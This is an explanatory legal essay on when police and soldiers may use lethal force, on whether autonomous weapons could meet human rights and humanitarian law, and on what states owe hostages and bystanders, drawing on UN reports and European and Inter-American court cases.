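# Lethal force by police, autonomous weapons, and the protection of hostages and bystanders

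## Police, autonomous weapons and the question of human control

An armed bank robbery is one of the few situations in which police may lawfully kill one person to save another. Suppose two armed robbers are holding eighteen hostages inside a bank while bystanders walk past on the pavement. If one of the robbers is about to shoot a hostage, a police officer at the door may shoot him first. Ordinarily, a human officer watches the robber, judges what he is about to do, and decides whether to fire.

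A machine, such as a small drone or a tracked robot with a camera and a gun, could take the officer's place. Its software would have to tell the robbers from the hostages, judge whether either robber was about to kill, and decide whether to fire. Whether a police force may leave these decisions to a machine matters to all twenty people in the bank, including the robbers, who still have a right to life, and to passers-by, who could be hit by bullets fired through the windows. Lawyers, diplomats and roboticists have argued for years about machines that kill, but mostly about their use in war. They have paid much less attention to policing, even though it comes under different law and often puts innocent people in the same room as the target.

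### What counts as an autonomous weapon

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person at a distance triggers every use of force. The operator of an armed drone, for example, may sit in a control room on the other side of the world and press the button that releases a missile. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and applies force without further human action. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) describes the drone operator as physically absent from the place where the force lands, and the person who activates an autonomous weapon as "psychologically" absent as well, because nobody decides on the spot to open fire.

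Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions when the debate began, and much of the thinking about police use is his. The definition of autonomous weapons is older and more widely shared. Heyns (2013) pointed out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that the US Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch both used a version of it, although Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and the Pentagon did not. But the definition had no official standing. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought 21 states and 13 independent experts together in March 2014, and reported that no internationally agreed definition existed (ICRC, 2014).

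Heyns specified that the word "autonomous" does not imply anything like free will or moral agency. He used it to distinguish these weapons from "automatic" systems such as household appliances, which work in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can operate in an open and changing setting, such as a bank with eighteen frightened people in it, but its actions there may be unpredictable.

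The word "decide" also needs care. American diplomats have objected that weapons do not make decisions, since people set the criteria and the machine matches sensor data against them. That is a fair description, and saying that a machine decides to shoot is shorthand for this process. But the shorthand also conveys that the weapon fires without any person having looked at this particular man and concluded that he must be shot.

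### From pulling the trigger to switching on

Heyns treated autonomy as a continuum, and the usual terms describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop of sensing, processing and acting. For police work, it helps to distinguish four positions on that continuum.

At one end of the range of human control, an officer fires the weapon herself. She may be a marksman with a rifle, or she may be sitting in a van, steering an armed robot by its camera and controlling its trigger. The robot changes where she is and what she can see, but it fires only when she triggers it.

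A machine may instead find the target and then wait for permission to fire. It scans the banking hall and marks a man by the counter as a robber, and the officer approves or refuses each shot. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, worked roughly like this. According to Heyns, it could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it, though it could also defend itself against enemy aircraft.

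An officer has less control if she can only veto the machine's decisions. The machine selects a target and fires unless she stops it. Heyns called this supervised autonomy and doubted that the veto was always effective, because robots often complete their processing in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the result. He concluded that in those circumstances she is in fact out of the loop.

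At the most autonomous end of the range, the officer switches the robot on, sends it through the door with instructions to stop the robbers, and plays no part in what follows. Heyns accepted that people would remain in a "wider loop" even here, because they write the goals into the software, choose to activate the machine and may be able to deactivate it. But when the officer sends the robot in, she cannot know whom it will shoot, where the hostages will be standing when it does, or whether one of the robbers will have put down his gun.

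A machine that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot is an autonomous weapon under the definition given above, because the shot needs no further human action. A machine that waits for approval is not, even though its software selects the target. The difference matters if the officer supervising the machine loses concentration for three seconds. A machine that needs her approval will not fire during that lapse, but one she can only veto will kill the man by the counter, who may be a cashier.

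The same hardware can operate with or without human control. Samsung Techwin's guard robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea detect people with infrared sensors. When Heyns wrote in 2013, people operated the robots, but they also had an "automatic mode".

Keeping an officer in the loop does not guarantee that the officer is really in charge. Someone who approves shot after shot from a blurred picture, with a second for each, does little more than press a button on request. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean that a person has enough knowledge, judgment and power to intervene for the use of force to be truly their decision. They broadly agree on using the phrase, but much less on what it means.

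### The two bodies of law

Human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind a state in how it treats people, in peace and in war. Its central text on killing is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. Under Article 4, states may not suspend this protection, even in a public emergency. They must also hold someone accountable when an arbitrary killing occurs. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials set more detailed standards for police. Human rights law governs the operation at the bank and protects robbers, hostages and bystanders. It would still apply if the government sent soldiers instead of police, because arresting robbers and rescuing hostages is law enforcement whoever does it.

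Humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs how parties fight in an armed conflict. Its main treaties are the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols. Among other things, it protects civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover two men robbing a bank, however well armed they are. Much of the writing on autonomous weapons nevertheless starts from this body of law. *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 Geneva Academy briefing, argues against this approach. Its first key message is that humanitarian law would never be the only law for these weapons, and in many instances would not be the primary one.

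### How policing came into the debate, and nearly fell out of it

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who investigates a subject for the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns's subject was unlawful killing, whether in war or outside it, so he had no reason to limit his work to armed conflict. His predecessor had examined lethal robots in a 2010 report and asked for an expert group on them. In April 2013 Heyns repeated that request and also urged states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing and using such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework.

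Heyns's report is mostly about war, but four of its 126 paragraphs deal with autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. Heyns observed that armed drones had moved easily beyond recognised battlefields and that autonomous weapons could do the same. A government might use them against domestic enemies, demonstrators, or suspects in a "war" on drugs. He cited one writer's point that such a force would not question its commanders or stage coups. He saw a particular risk of arbitrary killing in domestic law enforcement, because it would be hard for these weapons to meet the stricter requirements of human rights law.

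Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and twenty states responded. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), several of them, including Brazil, France, Britain and the United States, wanted the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to take up the matter instead. This treaty restricts particular weapons of war, and one of its protocols banned blinding lasers in 1995. In November 2013, 117 of its parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. This forum was narrower, because the mandate limited discussion to "the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

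The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and so was not a neutral observer, left the fullest account of who said what. Heyns spoke on the third day, in a personal capacity. He urged delegates not to ignore human rights law, which applies at all times and complements humanitarian law, and said it was equally important to pursue the matter in the Human Rights Council. Mexico backed him, warning that states could use these weapons outside armed conflict. The United States held that humanitarian law was the relevant framework because it governs weapons reviews under Article 36.

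They also disagreed about whether new law was needed. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former official in the George W. Bush administration who spoke at the meeting, told the Arms Control Association that many states thought international law already provided a robust framework. Heyns believed that new legal concepts would be necessary. The obvious candidate was meaningful human control, which Wareham called the main point of common ground among the states present, although the American delegation preferred the phrase "appropriate" levels of human judgment.

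Later that year, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties Statement on LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, also expressed concern about the use of these weapons in law enforcement, but said that such use lay beyond the convention's mandate. The choice of forum had therefore left a gap. The parties to the convention could discuss autonomous weapons used in war but not those used by police, and it was not clear which body was responsible for police use.

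Christof Heyns tried to get the UN's human rights bodies to take up the issue of autonomous weapons. In *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a 2014 interview or statement published by ICLA, his institute at the University of Pretoria, he admitted that he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement. He said he planned to write about police use next "because it is coming".

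### The uses Heyns foresaw, and what police have now

In an August 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns dropped the word "lethal" from the name for autonomous weapons. Police often use tear gas, rubber bullets or electric shocks where soldiers would use bullets, and he had come to think that a debate about "lethal" robots would leave these out.

The report lists the jobs for which police or private security firms might want unmanned weapons, whether remote-controlled or autonomous. These include controlling crowds, pursuing particular classes of offender, such as escaped prisoners or big-game poachers, guarding the perimeter of a high-security prison or a stretch of border, patrolling pipelines, and taking part in operations against drugs or terrorism. Heyns also considered hostage-taking, where a machine might use face recognition to identify the hostage-takers and direct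 force at them. This is the use most relevant to the bank. It differs from guarding a fence, where anyone who crosses the line is a target, because nearly everyone in the banking hall is someone the police have come to save.

Some of the hardware was already on the market or in development. The South African company Desert Wolf was producing the Skunk, a drone for controlling unruly crowds. In the United States, Chaotic Moon Studios was working on a drone that fires an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder or a fleeing suspect, and Vanguard Defense Industries had built the Shadowhawk, a drone that could carry grenade launchers, a 12-gauge shotgun or a long-range taser. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates were using autonomous robots to monitor crowds.

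The product closest to an autonomous weapon was also one of the simplest. The German company VDI Technologiezentrum had developed a system that releases doses of tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. Heyns described it as automatic. It applies force to a person without an officer's involvement, but the definitions do not settle whether a tripped sensor counts as selecting a target.

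In Dallas in 2016, police used a remotely controlled robot to kill a gunman with explosives. In 2014 Heyns had written that autonomous weapons were not yet in use, but that their use in law enforcement was coming. Spagnolo (2018), in *The Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems in Domestic Law Enforcement Operations*, still found an "apparent lack of practice" outside armed conflict, and suggested that this was why so few lawyers had tested the weapons against human rights law. In April 2025 a Human Rights Watch report, distributed through Creamer Media's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), still referred to their "expected use in law enforcement operations". The public record up to that date contains no confirmed case in which a police machine selected and shot a person without further human action. That record would not include secret trials or purchases, and it does not cover what any force has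 acquired since.

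## Why human rights law restricts killing more tightly than humanitarian law

A police officer who shoots a bank robber dead must justify the shot by what the robber was doing when she fired. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier usually has to justify only the choice of target, who must belong to the enemy's forces and must not have surrendered or been too badly wounded to fight. The same shot can therefore be lawful in battle but an unlawful killing in a bank.

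### The human rights test for lethal force

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life, but the Covenant does not list the circumstances in which a state may kill. In an April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council about policing, Heyns took "arbitrary" to mean unlawful by international standards and gathered the conditions that a killing has to meet. A killing that fails any of them is arbitrary, and the state must prove that it met them all.

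Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, a killing is not a breach if it results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from lawful detention, or to quell a riot or insurrection. This appears looser than a rule that permits killing only to save lives, because it lists arrest as a separate purpose. The European Court of Human Rights removed most of that difference in Nachova v. Bulgaria (2005), in which a military policeman had shot two unarmed conscripts as they ran away. The Court held that police may not shoot at a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if he will otherwise escape.

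The most precise wording is in Principle 9 of the UN Basic Principles of 1990. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but Heyns described them as widely accepted statements of the law. Under Principle 9, police may use firearms against people only when milder measures are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. Shooting to kill is subject to a stricter rule and is permissible only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns called this the "protect life" principle and argued that it covers every weapon designed and likely to be lethal, including missiles fired from drones. It would therefore also cover a gun mounted on a police robot.

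Some of Heyns's conditions apply long before anyone at the bank draws a gun. The state must have a domestic law that authorises lethal force, is available to the public, and meets international standards. Many laws don't meet those standards. Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries and often found phrases such as "use all reasonable means necessary", which leave nearly everything to the officer's judgment. A police robot that followed such a law exactly could still kill people in breach of the Covenant.

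The police must also have a legitimate aim, and the only legitimate aim of lethal force is to save someone from death or serious injury. They may not kill to recover the money, to disperse a protest or simply to catch a suspect. Suppose one of the robbers drops his gun and runs off with the cash, endangering nobody. If the police can stop him only by shooting him, they must let him go.

Necessity limits both whether police may use force and how much. Heyns borrowed a three-part analysis of necessity from the jurist Nils Melzer. Lethal force must be unavoidable, so an officer may not shoot if persuasion, a warning or a stun grenade would free the hostage. She may use no more force than the task requires, which rules out a burst of automatic fire where one round would be enough. The man she shoots must present an immediate threat, which Heyns put at "a matter of seconds, not hours". A robber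 who announces at noon that he will kill a hostage at six is not yet an immediate threat.

Proportionality limits how much force police may use, even when no lesser force would work. Heyns compared necessity to a ladder, which police climb from talking to shooting only as far as they must, and proportionality to a scale that determines how high they may go. If shooting a robber were the only way to stop him from burning the banknotes in a vault, the shot would be necessary for that purpose but still unlawful, because protecting money does not justify taking a life.

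The remaining condition, precaution, concerns what commanders do beforehand, and Heyns thought that people often overlooked it. By the time an officer is deciding whether to shoot, it may be too late to rescue the situation. He cited McCann v. the United Kingdom (1995), in which British soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court found that the lack of control and organisation of the operation as a whole violated the right to life, but that the soldiers' own use of force did not. By the same reasoning, if a police chief sent an armed robot into a bank, her decision to send it, her instructions and her choice of what it carried would all be open to review, even if its software worked exactly as designed. The Basic Principles also tell governments to equip police with a broad range of weapons and protective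 gear so that they have alternatives to a gun, which a robot carrying only a rifle would lack.

These conditions also protect the people around the suspect. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, set out its own version of the test in its General Comment No. 36. Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, summarised it in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026), a submission to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Under this test, officers must direct force carefully and only against the attacker, and must give a clear warning before firing unless the warning would unduly endanger them or someone else.

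### The humanitarian law rules

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules of attack for wars between states. Largely the same rules bind the parties to civil wars as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A member of the enemy's armed forces is a lawful target because of his status, even while he is eating, sleeping or retreating. He becomes *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and is no longer a target, when he surrenders, is captured, or is left defenceless by wounds or sickness, provided that he does not keep fighting or try to escape. Rebels in a civil war have no formal status as combatants, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looks at their function instead. In its view, someone whose continuing role in an armed group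 is to fight can be attacked at any time, like a soldier.

Other civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. As Saul recounted, the ICRC's guidance sets three requirements for direct participation, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things. It must cause that harm directly. And the person must intend it to support one side against the other. A farmer who ambushes a patrol meets the test, while one who sells the ambushers food does not. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that they are.

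Proportionality in humanitarian law has little in common with the police rule of the same name. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Only civilian losses count against the attack, and an enemy fighter's death normally counts in its favour. In policing, a suspect's life counts against the use of lethal force, and only a danger to another person's life, or of a comparably grave injury, can outweigh it.

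Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. These duties protect civilians, and nothing in Article 57 obliges an army to plan its attack so that fewer enemy soldiers die.

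| Question | Human rights law, in policing | Humanitarian law, in hostilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the state target? | A person whose conduct threatens death or serious injury | A person with the status of a combatant or the function of a fighter; a civilian only while taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Must it try capture first? | Yes, if capture or another milder measure could work | No general duty, but it must accept a surrender; the ICRC favours a limited duty |
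| How imminent must the threat be? | Seconds away | No imminent threat required |
| What incidental deaths does the law tolerate? | No set allowance; officers must aim only at the attacker and organise the operation to spare everyone else | Civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
| Does the target's own life count in the balance? | Yes | Not in the proportionality test |

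A bystander's death in a police operation is not always a violation, even though the law sets no allowance for incidental deaths in policing. Courts have judged such deaths by how the state planned and conducted the operation.

### Why the rules differ

Police owe protection to everyone in a bank robbery, including the robbers, whom they must keep alive for trial if they can. Heyns called the police "citizens in uniform", performing a function on behalf of other citizens. He also cited an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one in 25 of all violent deaths, which partly explains his caution.

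The police usually have practical advantages as well. They outnumber the robbers, can seal off the street, and can often wait. When a state controls the area and has time, it can reasonably require its officers not to shoot unless shooting is necessary to save a life.

In war, the opposing force is organised to kill or defeat the other side, and its members will keep trying until they are stopped. A platoon that had to wait until each enemy soldier raised his rifle would lose to one that did not. The rules must also be ones both armies could follow. In a war between states, an enemy soldier commits no crime merely by fighting, and he too may attack on sight. Humanitarian law therefore does little to protect fighters from each other while they fight, and concentrates on protecting civilians and people who have left the fight.

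This reasoning is weaker where one side already controls the area. Soldiers who surround an unarmed enemy officer in a town they occupy are in roughly the position of the police. In its guidance on direct participation, the ICRC argued that force against a lawful target should not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances, and that killing someone who could plainly be given the chance to surrender would defy basic notions of humanity. Several military lawyers objected that this was a policing standard with no basis in the treaties. The disagreement concerns a fairly narrow set of cases, since even the ICRC did not expect soldiers in open battle to attempt arrests.

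In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the human rights ban on arbitrary killing continues to apply in hostilities, but that humanitarian law then determines which killings are arbitrary. Similarly, the European Convention allows a state to derogate from Article 2 only for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". The stricter human rights test therefore applies unless the state can show that it was fighting an armed conflict and that the killing was part of the fighting.

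### One armed man under both regimes

Suppose a man with a rifle is holding a bank full of people hostage. At eleven o'clock he is sitting with the rifle across his knees. At noon he points it at a cashier and starts to count down from five. The cashier does what he wants, and at ten past twelve the gunman leaves the rifle on the counter and walks towards the back door. When he sees the officers outside, he puts up his hands.

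If he is a robber, the police may shoot him only during the countdown, and only if nothing less forceful would save the cashier. They may not shoot him while he is on the chair because, although he is dangerous, he is not within seconds of killing anybody. At the back door he is fleeing without a gun, so they should arrest him.

Now suppose he belongs to a rebel army in a civil war and has seized the bank as a strongpoint. Government soldiers may shoot him on the chair, during the countdown or on his way to the back door, because he remains a fighter throughout and walking away is not surrendering. They must consider the hostages each time. A rocket through the window would probably kill too many of them, but a clean shot at him on the chair would not. The two regimes lead to the same result again only when he raises his hands. From then on, shooting him is unlawful under both.

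The rebel can be targeted simply because he belongs to a category. The Geneva Academy calls this "categorical" targeting and contrasts it with the duty under human rights law to "individuate" force by justifying it against this person in these circumstances. It concluded that autonomous weapons could lawfully be used where humanitarian law permits categorical targeting, but that the scope for using them under human rights law is "extremely limited". Software targeting the rebel would already have the difficult task of identifying him correctly, recognising a surrender and accounting for the hostages around him. Software targeting the robber would also have to predict what he is about to do and establish that only killing him would prevent it.

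### When an armed conflict exists

Governments have an incentive to call their opponents enemies instead of criminals, because humanitarian law restricts killing less tightly, but the label does not determine which law applies. An armed conflict between two states exists as soon as one uses armed force against the other. For a conflict between a state and a group to count, the violence has to reach a certain intensity and the group has to be sufficiently organised. Riots and sporadic acts of violence do not qualify.

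International courts have developed indicators of intensity and organisation, and Saul listed many of them. Evidence of intensity includes the seriousness and spread of the clashes, the kinds of weapons on both sides, the number of troops and casualties, and whether civilians have had to flee. Evidence of organisation includes a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory, and the ability to recruit and train fighters and to negotiate and keep a ceasefire. Motive is not decisive, so a drug cartel could in principle become a party to an armed conflict. The Colombian guerrillas of the FARC were a party to one while also involved in organised crime.

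The United States has tested these limits at sea. According to a federal judge's account of the campaign, Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), President Donald Trump authorised military force on 25 July 2025 against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug-trafficking vessels, reportedly without requiring the military to positively identify any individual first. The strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September and later spread to the eastern Pacific. On 30 November 2026 the military blew up another boat, killing six people and bringing the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. No official tally exists, but The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) counted more than 70 disclosed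 strikes.

The administration's case rests on humanitarian law. It has told Congress that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels, that the cartels are armed groups, and that the alleged smugglers are "unlawful combatants". It has also told Congress that drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack, to which the United States may respond in self-defence. Trump has argued that the strikes reduce the supply of drugs and fatal overdoses. The Intercept (2025) reported that a Justice Department opinion concludes that the strikes are lawful and that the personnel who carry them out are immune from prosecution. If all this were right, the military could treat a boat's crew much like the rebel on the chair and would not need to show that anyone aboard was about to hurt somebody.

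Saul rejected every step of the argument. He wrote that the cartels were not using military violence against the United States, so the question of intensity did not arise, and that a government cannot create an armed conflict through a one-sided "turkey shoot" against suspected criminals. In his view, the groups also lacked the organisation of an armed force. Human rights law and the law of the sea therefore applied. Under these rules, a navy must first signal a vessel to stop, may then fire across its bows, and may use force against it only as a last resort and with every effort to spare life. The Americans had not claimed that anyone on the boats posed an imminent threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had indicated that they could have intercepted boats but chose to destroy them as a deterrent.

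The deaths the administration does cite are overdoses, which Saul said lie too far in the future and depend on too many other people's choices, from the distributor's to the user's, to count as imminent. If human rights law applies, relying on these deaths is the weakest part of the American case. A threat that arises weeks later, through several intermediaries, is a reason to seize the cargo, which the Coast Guard has long been able to do.

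Even in a genuine armed conflict, the crews would still have to be lawful targets. A Justice Department memorandum on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, asserts that civilians take a direct part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Critics writing in Just Security, an online law journal based at New York University, pointed out that the memorandum cites no authority for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's requirement of direct causation, since moving cocaine may bring in money for a group but does not itself inflict military harm.

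Some conduct is unlawful under either regime. During the first operation, in September 2025, two people survived the initial strike and were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military hit it again, a source told CBS News. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress said the two may still have been in the fight. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* concluded that this justification failed even if the United States was at war with the cartels, because humanitarian law protects the shipwrecked.

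The Justice Department issued its opinion on the strikes on 5 September 2025, three days after they began, and has kept it secret. Engelmayer held in September 2026 that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law", which removed some of its legal protection from disclosure. In late October he was still considering whether presidential privilege could keep it from the public. The secrecy is itself a defect under the human rights test, because the law that authorises a killing must be accessible to the public. The families of two Trinidadian men who died in an October 2025 strike have sued in a federal court in Massachusetts, but The Rio Times' *Latin America Defense Monitor* (2026) found no ruling as of 5 December 2026.

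The same government used the opposite label in January 2026, when it described its operation to seize Maduro in Venezuela as law enforcement. Saul thought this was wrong too, because American forces had started an international armed conflict by attacking another state's military, whatever the government called it. In January 2024 Ecuador's president declared an armed conflict within the country against 22 criminal groups and authorised the armed forces to "neutralize" them. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has repeatedly found that the violence did not meet the tests of intensity and organisation. These cases matter for police machines because a government that wanted to use an autonomous weapon against gangsters, and found human rights law in the way, could try to declare a war on them.

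### A hostage rescue during a real conflict

Peru in the 1990s was a harder case, because there was a real armed conflict and the operation was a rescue. On 17 December 1996, fourteen members of the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, a rebel group, seized the Japanese ambassador's residence in Lima during a reception and took hundreds of hostages. They released most of them over the following weeks but kept 72. On 22 April 1997, commandos stormed the building, partly through tunnels they had dug beneath it. One hostage, two commandos and all fourteen rebels died.

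In Cruz Sánchez et al. v. Peru (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered three of the fourteen deaths, which relatives alleged had occurred after the commandos overpowered the rebels. The Court applied the right to life in the American Convention on Human Rights. Because Peru was in an internal armed conflict, the Court interpreted that right in light of Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions, which protects people no longer taking part in hostilities. In the Court's view, the rebels were not civilians and could claim this protection only once they were no longer fighting.

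The Court's decision on each of the three deaths depended on whether the person was already out of the fight when killed. Witnesses had seen Eduardo Cruz Sánchez alive in the custody of state agents, with his hands tied, before he died of a gunshot wound. The Court held Peru responsible for killing him arbitrarily. Herma Luz Meléndez Cueva and Víctor Peceros Pedraza died inside the residence during the rescue. The Court found too little evidence that they had been out of the fight, and did not hold Peru responsible for their deaths.

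Under the ordinary police standard, Peru would have had to show that each of those two was threatening a life when the commandos fired. The wartime context made Peru's position easier, even though the operation was meant to save hostages, as it would be at a bank. The context made no difference for Cruz Sánchez, because both bodies of law forbid killing a hostage-taker once he is tied up. It would be unlawful, in war or in policing, to use a machine against him that could not recognise that he was a prisoner.

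### The case for human judgment in war

Many lawyers think a machine would need more than accuracy to follow humanitarian law. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, noted in 2010 that soldiers must use judgment to tell who is a lawful target, sometimes in rapidly changing circumstances that are hard to categorize. A man with a rifle outside a village may be a rebel, a shepherd guarding his flock or a rebel about to surrender. Deciding whether three civilian deaths are "excessive" compared with the capture of a bridge also takes judgment, because the two have no common unit of measurement.

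For reasons like these, the Geneva Academy concluded that people must exercise "active and constant" control over every individual attack in hostilities. They must limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice when circumstances change and adjust the operation. They must also determine, in good time, which body of law governs the weapon's use of force. The answer depends on the whole situation and can change while the weapon is running. A sentry robot at a military camp may face rebels one night and a hungry teenager climbing the fence for food the next. If nobody is there to notice the difference, the robot will apply wartime rules to the teenager, even though a burglary is a matter for law enforcement.

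Others accept that humanitarian law binds people, not weapons, but think a commander can make the legal judgments in advance. On this view, which the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* supports, she complies with the law if she considers where the weapon will operate, whom it is likely to encounter and how many civilians may be nearby, and doesn't use it if the expected harm would be excessive. Britain told the Geneva talks in 2016 that humanitarian law could deal with advances in automation, as it had with earlier military technology. The argument for judging in advance is most convincing where civilians are few and the situation changes slowly, as with a weapon that fires at warships in the open sea. It is much less convincing in a town, where what the commander knew when she switched the weapon on may no longer be true ten minutes later.

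If the Geneva Academy is right, the rules for war and policing differ less than the table suggests, but they still differ. A commander in battle must control the attack, and one attack may include many shots at many fighters. Outside hostilities, the Academy says a person must be continuously and personally engaged in "every instance of force application". At the bank, a person would have to decide separately whether to use force against the robber at the counter and against his partner by the door.

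## What the state owes to hostages and bystanders

A robber who points his gun at a cashier can lose the law's protection for a few seconds, but the cashier and a man walking past the window keep theirs, even though police bullets may kill either of them. The state must not kill the cashier arbitrarily, and it must do what it reasonably can to stop the robber from killing her. These duties can conflict, and the police can't resolve the conflict just by holding their fire, because the robber may then kill her.

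The state's duty to save a hostage has limits. It arises when the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and had some control over the situation. Even then, the European Court of Human Rights held in its judgment on the Moscow theatre siege that the authorities need only take feasible measures, and that the duty must not become "an impossible or disproportionate burden".

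### Intended, foreseen and risked deaths

Suppose one of the robbers promises to free seventeen hostages if the police shoot the eighteenth, a woman who once testified against him. A marksman who agreed would intend her death, because killing her would be his means of freeing the others. No rule on police use of force permits this, since she threatens nobody.

Now suppose the robber holds the cashier tightly in front of him, so any bullet powerful enough to stop him will first pass through her chest. The marksman doesn't need her to die and would be glad if she lived, but he foresees that she will almost certainly die. If she were instead standing half a metre to the robber's left, and the marksman missed one shot in fifty at that range, he would only be accepting a risk to her life by firing.

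Many moral philosophers think the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it matters a great deal. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, if the good achieved is great enough. In the rulings on hostages, the difference between foreseeing a death and risking one has mattered more, although it is only a matter of degree. A 2 per cent chance of killing the cashier is a risk and a 98 per cent chance is close to knowledge, but none of the courts discussed here said where one becomes the other.

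A death that nobody intended can still violate the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights reads Article 2 of the European Convention as covering force that kills someone as "an unintended outcome" (extract from *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*). If police kill a hostage by mistake, the state must therefore show that the force they used was absolutely necessary. In *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus*, Schermers (1996) likewise concluded from *McCann* that an accidental killing breaches Article 2 if the force used was disproportionate to its aim.

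### Gibraltar and Chlorakas

The soldiers who opened fire in McCann thought they were protecting bystanders, though the case involved no hostages. In March 1988, plainclothes British soldiers shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar. According to Rights and Security International's *McCann and Others v UK*, the authorities were trying to prevent an attack on a military parade and believed that a car the suspects had parked contained a bomb. Commanders had told the soldiers that the suspects could set it off by pressing a button. But the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

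In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine. It faulted the planners of the operation, not the soldiers who shot the three suspects. The planners had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. They had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed on guesses to the soldiers as certainties, which made the shooting almost unavoidable. Britain had to pay £38,700 in costs but no damages, because the suspects had been planning a bombing. The dissenting judges thought the majority had relied on hindsight.

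The same reasoning would apply if a commander at the bank heard a bang and told her marksman that the robbers had started killing hostages. Even if he shot someone in good faith, the state might still be responsible for the death, because she had presented a guess as a fact.

Two years after McCann, the Court decided a case in which rescuers killed the hostage. On Christmas Eve 1993, Lefteris Andronicou was holding his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, in a flat in Chlorakas, outside Paphos, Cyprus. He had a shotgun, and the police feared that he would kill her and himself around midnight. They sent in food laced with a sleeping drug, but the couple didn't eat it. Shortly before midnight, four officers of the MMAD, a special police unit, broke in through the front door with machine guns while four others fired tear gas into the flat from outside. Andronicou fired, slightly wounding an officer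 and Constantinou. Two other officers then opened fire in the small living room, killing him and fatally wounding her.

In *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The judges split five to four, according to Hellicar's *MMAD `did not use excessive force’ in Chlorakas shoot-out*, and the majority held that the force had not exceeded what was absolutely necessary. They regretted the amount of firepower but declined to substitute their own judgment for that of officers acting in the heat of the moment. One dissenter thought that "absolutely necessary" had to mean that no other course of action was possible, and found the means seriously out of proportion to an operation meant only to save the hostage and arrest her captor.

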